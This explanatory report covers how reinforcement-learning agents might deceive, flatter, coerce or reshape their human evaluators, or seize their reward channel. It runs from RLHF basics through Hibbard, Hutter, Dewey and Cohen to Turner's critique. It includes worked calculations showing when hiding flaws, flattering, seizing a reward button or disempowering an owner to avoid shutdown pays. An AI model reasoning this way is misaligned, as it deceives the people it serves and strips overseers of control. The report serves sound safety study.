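# The human evaluator as a manipulable part of an AI's reward channel

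## How reward reaches an agent and where people stand in the path

In reinforcement learning, an AI system called the agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. A simple rule can produce the score for some tasks, such as chess, where a program gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For many other tasks, such as writing a helpful answer to a question, nobody has such a rule, so developers ask people to compare or rate what the agent produces. Because these people are part of the world the agent acts on, it can raise its score by doing the work well and sometimes also by frightening, misleading or gradually changing them.

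In this report, the reward channel is everything between what happens in the world and the reward number the agent receives. The evaluator is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose judgement supplies the reward.

### Reinforcement learning

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, the thermostat settles on a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

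What the agent maximizes is the total reward it can expect over a whole run of steps, called an episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and the action at step t, r is the reward function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum runs over many steps, an agent can do well by accepting a low reward now to get more later. A chess program learns to sacrifice a piece for this reason, and an agent could likewise benefit from gradually changing a person's tastes.

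The formula treats r as fixed and out of the agent's reach. In a real building, however, a program computes r from a sensor on the wall, and an agent with an arm could use a cigarette lighter to keep the sensor at 70 degrees in a freezing room. The implemented reward function is the actual rule or program that turns information about the world into a number. When people do the judging, the function's inputs pass through them.

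### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT, replaces the missing rule with one learned from people's judgements. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In terms of the thermostat example, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

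The fitting step rests on an assumption that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, set out in detail. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

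Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because only differences in score matter, a rater who picks the better of two wrong answers tells developers which one was less wrong, but not that both were wrong. The last step trains the policy to maximize its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving its answers.

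In the arrangements Lambert describes, evaluators only pick one of two answers, mark a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, or click a thumb up or down. Developers often reduce the graded scales to a record of which answer won. Evaluators are also known to prefer longer answers, answers with a good opening, and answers that flatter them or agree with what they already think. The reward model can learn these biases too.

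While the policy trains against a finished reward model, no person sees what it writes. Its outputs are scored by the reward model, which was fitted to earlier raters' preferences, including their mistakes. But developers often repeat the cycle and collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers. Meta collected data in 14 stages for Llama 2. A habit that wins raters over in one stage can therefore shape the reward model for the next.

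People are no longer the only evaluators. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often train on the result of the check. Elsewhere they may have another language model compare answers or score them against a written list of criteria. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one human preference at about a dollar or more, and one from a leading AI model at under a cent. But AI feedback has not completely replaced human data, and many in the industry regard good human data as a serious technical advantage.

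### One piece of work, followed through the channel

Suppose an AI agent prepares a market study for the owner of a bakery chain, who wants to know whether to open a shop in a second town. The reward channel begins with the state of the world, in which one of three yearly sales files failed to load and the agent filled the gap with a guess. The owner, who is the evaluator, sees a tidy twenty-page document but not the log that records the failed file. From the document, she forms the belief that the forecast rests on three full years of data. She combines this belief with what she wants, chiefly a forecast she can safely bet money on, and reports a verdict, such as four stars out of five or a preference for this study over a rival draft. A database records her verdict, or a reward model learns from it. The channel ends with the reward number, which is all the training algorithm uses.

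Coercion, deception and reshaping act on different links in the path to reward. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes coercion as a forced restriction of a person's room to decide. Coercion acts on the person's report. If the agent threatens to wipe the company's accounts unless it gets five stars, the owner can see and know that the study is poor, still want a good one, and type five anyway. Deception acts earlier, on what she sees or believes, as when the agent hides the log or falsely writes that the data are complete. She then gives a sincere rating based on a false belief.

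Reshaping changes what the evaluator wants. Over a year of studies, the agent might lead her to value brisk confidence above accuracy, so that she sincerely gives five stars to a confident guess, knowing it is a guess. She need not hold any false belief, which makes this influence hard to tell from ordinary change. People also revise what they want for good reasons, and an agent that used sound evidence to show her why a range of forecasts is better than a single figure would also be changing her standards. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the two by process. Rational persuasion gives a person facts and reasons she can examine, while manipulation bypasses her ability to reason.

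The last links need no person at all. An agent with access to the ratings database could write in the five stars itself.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the middle of this chain mathematically. Its simplest example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no errors cannot tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried to install anything. In the model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what she observed, and judges each piece of work by its expected value under that belief.

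In an invented example, a complete study is worth 10 to the bakery owner, a study with a hidden gap is worth 2, and a study that openly flags the missing year is worth 5, since she can allow for the gap. The study with the hidden gap looks clean, so she is 80% sure that its data are complete and values it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. She correctly values the study that flags the gap at 5. By the formula above, she will prefer the study with the hidden gap about 97 times in 100, although it is worth less than half as much to her.

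Lang and colleagues show that this generalizes to cases where each course of events always produces the same observations. Given unlimited comparisons, the best policy under RLHF is the one whose work looks best to the evaluator. The gap between how good the work looks and how good it is would close if she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because she would then discount clean-looking documents by the right amount. Real evaluators rarely know that much. In the model, what she wants is also fixed, so it covers deceiving her but not reshaping what she wants.

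### Observed and intended reward, gaming and tampering

The number that comes out of the owner's rating is the observed reward. The intended reward is the number the agent would have received if the reward matched what the designers want. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who call the second one the true reward, connect the two with a corruption function C that can differ from state to state:

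$$\hat{r}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{r}(s)\big)$$

The dot marks true reward and the hat marks observed reward. The function that maps one to the other may change nothing in most states, but in a few it can turn a true 0 into an observed 1. A well-known example comes from a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It collected a high score but lost every race.

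Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even a clever agent cannot work out from its rewards which of them to distrust. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent's experience is identical in both worlds, but a policy that earns high true reward in one earns low true reward in the other. No policy can therefore bring its worst-case shortfall in true reward below half that of the worst policy. The agent needs something more to rely on, such as a set of situations in which the designers have made sure that the reward is correct.

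Observed reward can differ from intended reward in two ways, which Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing the process that computes reward. The racing boat did this while the score counter worked exactly as its programmers had built it. In reward tampering, the agent gains reward by improperly influencing that process. In Everitt and Hutter's toy world, the agent earns a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses one for each rock, and it could tamper by rewriting the program so that rocks count as diamonds. They divide tampering further by its target, which may be the reward function, the human feedback that trains it, or the information it takes in.

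The line between gaming and tampering is harder to draw when the channel includes a person rather than a program. If the owner has always liked long studies and the agent pads its text, the agent is gaming, because she judges just as she did before. If the agent spends a year misleading her into believing that length is the mark of rigour, it is tampering. A flattering cover note is harder to classify, because it exploits a weakness she already had but also changes her mood while she decides how many stars to give.

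### Planning for reward and selection by reward

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Some agents could also think about their reward and plan how to get it, but training does not require this. The thermostat, for example, ends up with the rule "heat when the room is below 70", which does not refer to reward.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A system may fail to learn a behaviour it has an incentive for, because it had too little data or capacity or because training settled on another strategy. It may also learn the behaviour without any planning.

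Suppose two agents both leave the failed file out of the market study. The first reasons that the owner will not check the log and that a clean document will earn more stars. The second does not reason this way, but it has developed a habit of leaving out caveats because drafts without them scored slightly better over thousands of training examples. Akbulut and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for deliberately caused false beliefs, so by their standard perhaps only the first agent deceives. Both agents still mislead the owner, and on the invented numbers above, ordinary training is enough to produce the second agent's behavior.

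The difference matters a great deal, though, for predicting what the two agents will do next. If the first agent, the planner, learns that the owner has begun to read the logs, it has a reason to become candid at once. The second will probably keep leaving out caveats until new training changes the habit. If both gain access to the ratings database for the first time, the planner may see a chance to exploit it, even though no training episode ever rewarded doing so. The second agent has no particular reason to touch the database, unless something it learned elsewhere carries over.

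### Reading a causal influence diagram

Much of the theory of tampering uses causal influence diagrams. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, round chance nodes for events, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for the reward it maximizes. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The main rule is that an agent can have an incentive to tamper with X only if a directed path runs from its action through X to its reward, because otherwise it either cannot affect X or gains nothing by doing so.

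Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a precise version of the rule for a single decision and apply it to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the later opinions are on a path from the choice of posts to the reward. The system may therefore gain by stirring up strong emotions if an emotional user is easier to predict. The opinions the user started with also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts, so under the rule the system has no incentive to change them.

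For the market study, the path runs from the agent's action to what the owner sees, then to her belief, her rating, the record and the reward. If earlier studies influence what she wants, her wants are on a path as well. The path still counts even though she is free to choose the rating, because Everitt and Hutter include paths that pass through other agents' decisions. They exclude influence that increases reward only through the agent's own later choices. For example, an agent that asks the owner which town she has in mind is getting information for its next step, so its incentive to ask is not a tampering incentive.

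A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove only that some set of probabilities fitting the diagram would create the incentive. In a given case the effect might be zero or too small to matter, and they acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. A path also doesn't show whether the influence is honest. A good study, too, raises the agent's reward through what the owner sees and believes, and her ratings would be useless for training if it didn't. Even drawing the diagram takes judgement, because it is not obvious how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences.

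According to Carroll and colleagues, the strength of such an incentive depends on how easily the system can influence people and how long it collects reward. In the usual form of RLHF, an episode is a single prompt and its answer, so an answer that changed a rater's tastes would gain no further reward from that change within the episode. If an agent's training episode instead covered a year of studies for the same owner, changing the owner's tastes could increase its reward on every later study.

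## The early arguments about reward buttons and human teachers

Years before developers trained language models on human ratings, a few researchers tried to work out what a far more capable agent might do to the people who rewarded it. They often pictured the reward as a button that a person presses when the agent does well. Most of their writing on this is very short, in one important case a single paragraph, and concerns agents that nobody could build at the time.

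### Rewarding a machine for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to give intelligent machines something like love for people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because every law is ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could search it for loopholes. He suggested that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then build the trained recognizer into much more intelligent machines as their source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were not.

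In this design the recognizer is the implemented reward function, and everyone it watches is an evaluator without being asked for a judgment. Hibbard saw that if the machine's reward were the average happiness of all people, actions that led to the deaths of unhappy people could raise its score. He therefore wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

In a May 2003 email, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), objected that "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, would satisfy such a machine, as would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He added that the machine would seem to work properly until it had the physical power to replace people and expected to win the fight.

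Hibbard (2003) replied in an email, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that Yudkowsky was describing a crude reflex. He argued that an intelligent mind would have a model of the world that connects happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, he wrote, but it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

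The example doesn't help him much. Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound, whereas his machine's reward would come from the recognizer's output. A better model of the world could help the machine predict what makes people flourish, but also what a drug would do to their faces and voices. Even a recognizer good enough to reject the mannequins would have no basis for rejecting a drugged person's smile, since it is a real smile on a human face.

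Hibbard and Yudkowsky went on arguing, mostly about fake smiles. In *Magical Categories*, an essay that opens with Hibbard's proposal, Yudkowsky again suggested that the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard called this contradictory, since a machine able to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. He also expected that, by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, the built-in recognizer would be more accurate than any person. He may have been right, but an accurate recognizer would not stop the machine from drugging people.

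Hibbard (2012) conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. By then he had replaced smiles with a richer target, "long-term life satisfaction". He still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong, but called it moot. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) added that his 2001 design might cause agents to alter people so that they express more happiness. His illustration shows an agent that earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps.

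### AIXI, an ideal learner

Hibbard's 2012 note presents his mistake as one case of a problem that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had described in a 2005 book about AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) compares AIXI to a chess computer powerful enough to examine every possible combination of moves. AIXI examines every possible course of action in every world that a computer program could describe. It gives simpler worlds more weight, drops those that conflict with its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

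Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a universal computer U and stands for one way the world might work. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards from the present step k to the last step m. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI picks the best action a at each step and averages over the observations o and rewards r that might come back.

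No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, though approximations have learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules in advance. AIXI is useful here because its definition specifies exactly what the agent is trying to do. The reward is just a number that arrives with each observation. Some of the programs AIXI considers describe a world in which a person presses a button after good work. The same programs predict what happens to the number if somebody frightens that person, or if a robot arm reaches the button. AIXI values a reward the same however it was obtained.

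### Hutter on human teachers

Hutter took up this possibility in one paragraph on pages 238 and 239 of *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The same paragraph appears in his long article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, dated 2003. The paragraph follows remarks about robots with bodies, which have to look after themselves because a robot with a flat battery gets no further reward.

One early argument was that a clever enough agent could earn more reward by threatening or "psychologically manipulating" the people who teach it. In both cases, the person still hands out the reward.

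Hutter then calls this a general problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. His reason covers only the ability to manipulate, and whether such an intelligence would have a motive depends on its goals. AIXI has a motive because it maximizes only reward.

The rest of the paragraph deals with cases where there are no humans to manipulate, for example because the reward "serves a survival function". AIXI might then hack its reward directly. Hutter expects that it will probably resist, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he notes that most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason. The comparison is somewhat convincing for a robot whose reward comes from its battery gauge, because if the gauge always reads full, the robot can't tell when to recharge. It is much less convincing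 for an agent with a reward button, since holding the button down does the agent no harm unless somebody objects. Hutter never applies the drug argument to manipulating or threatening teachers.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard suggest that most people resist drugs because they can foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now think bad. AIXI lacks this reason to avoid hacking its reward, because it has no motive other than reward that the hacking could spoil.

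In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain living in society and listed questions about how it would behave. He answered "likely no" to whether it would hack its reward system, but referred readers to work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had shown that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would take control of their own inputs. He didn't answer whether the robot would manipulate or threaten a teacher, and he described many of the questions as essentially unexplored.

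Yudkowsky attributed a much stronger claim to Hutter. He wrote that Hutter had realized, after some discussion with people at the Singularity Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. When a reader asked Hutter about this, he replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky said he might have misremembered, but he suspected that Hutter had been persuaded and later changed his mind. He recalled Hutter responding to the worry with a variant of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply, so that it would sit and press its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. A colleague seemed to confirm the story but had overheard a conversation with a different researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber. The attribution therefore rests on Yudkowsky's memory, which Hutter disputes, and what Hutter had published by then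 supports only the milder claim about manipulation and threats.

Hutter's later papers are less reassuring. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, state that reinforcement learners have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. Wireheading is an older, looser name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. The name recalls experiments of the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains, even when it meant not eating. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, review arguments that learners such as AIXI would seek arbitrary power, "including over us", to intervene in their own reward. An earlier paper on the same theme, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, mentions AIXI's "eventual degeneration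 into reward hijacking". These papers don't settle what Hutter said in conversation years before, but they come close to the view he disowned.

### Replacing, coercing and disempowering people

In Hutter's account, the agent may deceive or frighten its human teachers, but it does not replace them. Daniel Dewey drew a more drastic conclusion in the 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. As Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarize it, AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards, and an agent that depends on human users for reward will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. People sleep, get bored and change their minds. They are also there to withhold reward when the work is bad, but a pure reward maximizer would treat this as unreliability too. Dewey proposed instead building agents that learn what people value, using whatever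 their designers specify as evidence.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an agent meets the letter of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. Hibbard treats it as another name for what he calls corrupting the reward generator, where the agent alters the people whose judgements it relies on. Bostrom's term is broader, because it also fits goals that no human judges. His treatment therefore makes the manipulable evaluator part of a wider problem, which is how to state any goal so that a very capable agent cannot satisfy it in an unwelcome way.

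A group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley brought the argument into mainstream machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligence and used an office-cleaning robot as their running example. They note that whatever computes a reward is part of the physical world, like the thermostat's sensor, so an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with it. They consider this especially worrying when a human is part of the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

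Hutter's condition was superior intelligence, but Amodei and colleagues' is a broad range of actions, which an agent could have without being cleverer than its evaluator at everything. They granted that such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the day, but warned that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward will not be inclined to stop using it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a fuller account of why the agent might harm people. It likens the agent to a trained grizzly bear that has worked out where the fish come from and no longer cares about its trainer's games. An agent in control of its reward no longer needs people to provide it, and can collect the maximum at every step, forever, even when it can't find a way to do what they ask. But its operators might notice and switch it off. To keep the reward coming, it would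 need to prevent a shutdown and secure its electricity and spare parts, which may give it a reason to disempower or eliminate people.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, these statements come to the following argument.

1. People supply the agent's reward, or are able to change it or cut it off. (This concerns the set-up.)
2. The agent does whatever it expects will bring it the most reward over the period it plans for. (Motivation.)
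3. The agent has some way of getting reward without doing what people want, such as deceiving, threatening, altering or replacing them. (Capability.)
4. The agent can discover this way and predict roughly what would follow. (Capability.)
5. At least one such way brings more expected reward than honest work, even after the agent allows for the effort and for the risk that people will stop it. (Here manipulation must be cheaper than doing the task.)
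6. Therefore the agent will deceive, threaten, alter or replace people instead of doing what they want.

The conclusion follows from the five premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Hibbard in effect denied the second in his 2003 reply, because he assumed that an intelligent machine would come to value the lives of the people smiling. Critics who doubt that training by reward produces agents that pursue reward also reject the second premise. It is true of AIXI by definition, so AIXI is a clean test case but poor evidence about whether the premise is true of other systems.

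Hutter's paragraph supports the two capability premises most directly, although "superior to humans" states them bluntly. An agent needs an opportunity to manipulate a particular person in a particular setting. A tired rater who sees only a finished document gives it that opportunity, while a careful rater with access to the logs might not.

The early writers say least about the fifth premise. Hutter's drug argument, which denies it, covers only direct hacking. The fifth premise does not follow from the third and fourth, because intelligence makes both cheating and honest work easier, so even a very clever agent may not find cheating the easier of the two. An agent that already earns nearly all the available reward by doing its job has little to gain from attacking its evaluator, unless it is worried about losing that reward later.

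### When seizing the button pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the fifth premise depends on. Suppose the owner of the bakery chain presses a button at the end of each day on which the agent's work satisfies her, and each press is worth 1 point. The agent plans for T days. Honest work satisfies her on a given day with probability p, so it is worth pT points in all. Seizing the button takes d days of preparation, during which the agent earns nothing. Then, with probability q, the owner catches the agent and switches it off for good. Otherwise it collects 1 point a day until the end. Seizing the button beats honest work when

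$$(1-q)(T-d) > pT$$

Let T be 100 days, p 0.8 and d 10 days.

| What the agent does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |
| Seizes the button, with a 5% chance that she catches it | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 |
| Seizes the button, with a 20% chance that she catches it | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| The same 20% chance, but she only sends it back to honest work | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 72 = 86.4 |
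| Seizes the button at 5%, then faces a 1% chance each day that she switches it off | about 57 |

With permanent shutdown as the penalty, seizing the button stops being worthwhile for the agent once the chance of getting caught passes one in nine, or about 11%. If the owner merely sends the agent back to work, the break-even chance is about 56%.

The last row shows why disempowerment is a worry. Over 90 days, a 1% daily chance of shutdown cuts the value of the seized button by about a third, which makes honest work the better choice. If the agent could take away the owner's power to switch it off, the value would return to 85.5. Disempowering her is therefore worth almost 29 points to the agent, even though it already has the button.

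With these numbers, even a risk-free seizure has to run for more than 50 days in total before it makes up for the ten days without reward. An agent that looks only a few seconds ahead, like the variant Yudkowsky remembered, would never begin the preparation. A more able worker would also leave the button alone if its honest work satisfied the owner on 95 days out of 100, because it would earn 95 points instead of the 90 available from a risk-free seizure.

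That last result depends on the limit of one point a day. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* assumes that an agent that controls its reward can collect far more than people would ever have given it. If the agent could press the seized button ten times a day, a successful seizure would bring 900 points, and the attempt would be worthwhile unless the owner had more than a 91% chance of catching it.

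The calculation also supports Yudkowsky's remark that a dangerous machine would seem to work properly at first. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of catching the agent this year but only a 5% chance next year, after giving it more access. This year seizing the button is worth 45 points and honest work is worth 80, so the agent works honestly. Next year it seizes the button. Its good record would give her no warning, because the agent was making the same calculation when it worked honestly.

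Flattery might earn the agent more than any option in the table. Suppose it needs no preparation and raises the share of days on which the owner presses the button from 80% to 90%, with a 1% risk that she sees through it at the start and switches the agent off. Flattery is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 100, or about 89 points. The agent would never have to touch the button, and the owner would see only that her days with it were going well.

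## Whether an agent trained by reward comes to aim at reward

The argument about reward buttons applies only to an agent that does whatever it expects will bring the most reward, as AIXI does by definition. The systems developers train, however, are neural networks, and a high reward in training does not show whether a network is pursuing reward, doing the task for its own sake, or following habits aimed at neither.

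### Two explanations of the same rewards

Hutter (2005) and Dewey (2011) started from agents whose goal was reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) start from an agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. They find that such an agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward.

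In an article for The Conversation, they illustrate this with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 indicating how good the world is. The box is never wrong, so the example leaves out the problem of mistaken evaluators. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. After a while, the agent can see that its reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded.

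Call these the box hypothesis and the camera hypothesis. The agent's relative confidence in them should change with evidence according to Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{box}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{camera})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{box})}$$

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. The last fraction is then 1, so no number of further observations will change the agent's confidence.

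The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. No similar experiment could refute the camera hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera.

The same thing can happen when people do the judging. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person, and it tests what the reward depends on by gluing a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. The bakery owner's agent has a hypothesis for each link in the reward channel. Its reward might depend on how good the market study is, how good the owner believes it is, the rating she gives, or the number in the database. Her honest ratings of good studies are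 consistent with all four. If the agent once frightened her into giving five stars for bad work and received the reward, it would learn that it didn't need her good opinion.

Her business could try to teach the agent otherwise by having its trainers put paper over the camera and press a button to signal that those rewards don't count. Michael Cohen considered this idea in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which again fits everything that has happened. But this hypothesis is a little more complicated, and Cohen thought that enough measures like this might make it too complicated for the agent ever to take seriously. He wanted other researchers to find out whether that could work.

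### From the ambiguity to taking control

An agent that entertains the camera hypothesis has not yet done anything wrong. In the interview, Cohen gave six assumptions that lead from there to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what information is worth.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
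4. Experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart cost it little.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable ones at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to run the experiment. A rough calculation shows how they work together. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, g the extra reward per step it could get by controlling what the camera sees, n the number of steps it cares about, and c the cost of the test. The test is worthwhile when

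$$p \times g \times n > c$$

Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, so that g is 0.4, and the agent loses at most one step's reward, 0.6, by running the test. An agent that plans for 10,000 steps should run the test if it thinks the camera hypothesis has more than about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being true. An agent that cares only about the next five rewards should run it only if it puts that chance at 30% or more.

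Once the agent has settled on the camera hypothesis, it can always use more power to make the camera a little safer from comets, cosmic rays or people. Cohen expects it to keep going even when this only raises its chance of permanent maximum reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, because its goal gives it no reason to stop. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and by the sixth assumption they would lose the competition for it. Under the box hypothesis, the agent might also seek power, but it would use that power to make the world better, because the box, by stipulation, measures how good the world is.

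Cohen gives cases where his assumptions fail. A chess program violates the third assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves Earth and a computer simulating a chess game. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards violates the fourth, and researchers have proposed training agents this way. Cohen also designed an agent that violates the second. It judges each plan by whichever reasonably plausible model of the world predicts the worst outcome, so it avoids anything very new.

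The fifth assumption is also open to dispute. One of the interviewers pointed out that large, well-organized groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Other AI systems might guard against a takeover. Cohen answered that guards trained by reward would have the same weakness, because a very advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever if they let it proceed, and they would have no reason to refuse. This is a serious problem for any plan to have AI models evaluate other AI models, if the evaluators do aim at reward.

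He doubted that a milder version of the argument would hold for agents too weak to take over, because people would switch them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad. But the threat of being switched off deters obvious tampering much more than it deters flattery.

### Reward as something that shapes the agent

The most contested part of the argument is its starting assumption that the agent treats its reward as information about what it should try to do. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training by reward will not usually produce an agent whose main goal is reward. He calls such an agent a reward optimizer, meaning that it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

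The simplest training method he has in mind, called REINFORCE, changes the network's internal settings θ after each action by the following rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last term is the change that would make action *a* more likely in situation *s*. The reward *R* only scales this change, and *α* is a small constant. *R* does not have to be an input to the network. Turner describes reward as strengthening whatever thoughts and decisions led to it.

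Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash and cans, so each press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". Later, the robot discovers that the button causes the reward. Turner argues that it still has no reason to seize the button, because its training never strengthened thoughts about getting reward. He adds that it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the trash would stay on the floor.

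Turner disputes the reply that training selects whichever agent gets the most reward and so will produce an agent that wants reward. He thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that most people's main aim is to have many descendants, because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving them. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal, and wanting to reach red things.

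Some mathematical theorems show that a learning algorithm must end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that they don't apply to agents in the real world, which won't meet the theorems' conditions. For example, the theorems require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that tried each one even once would soon destroy itself. Similarly, people's brains don't force them to cross the world for cocaine, however rewarding they would find it.

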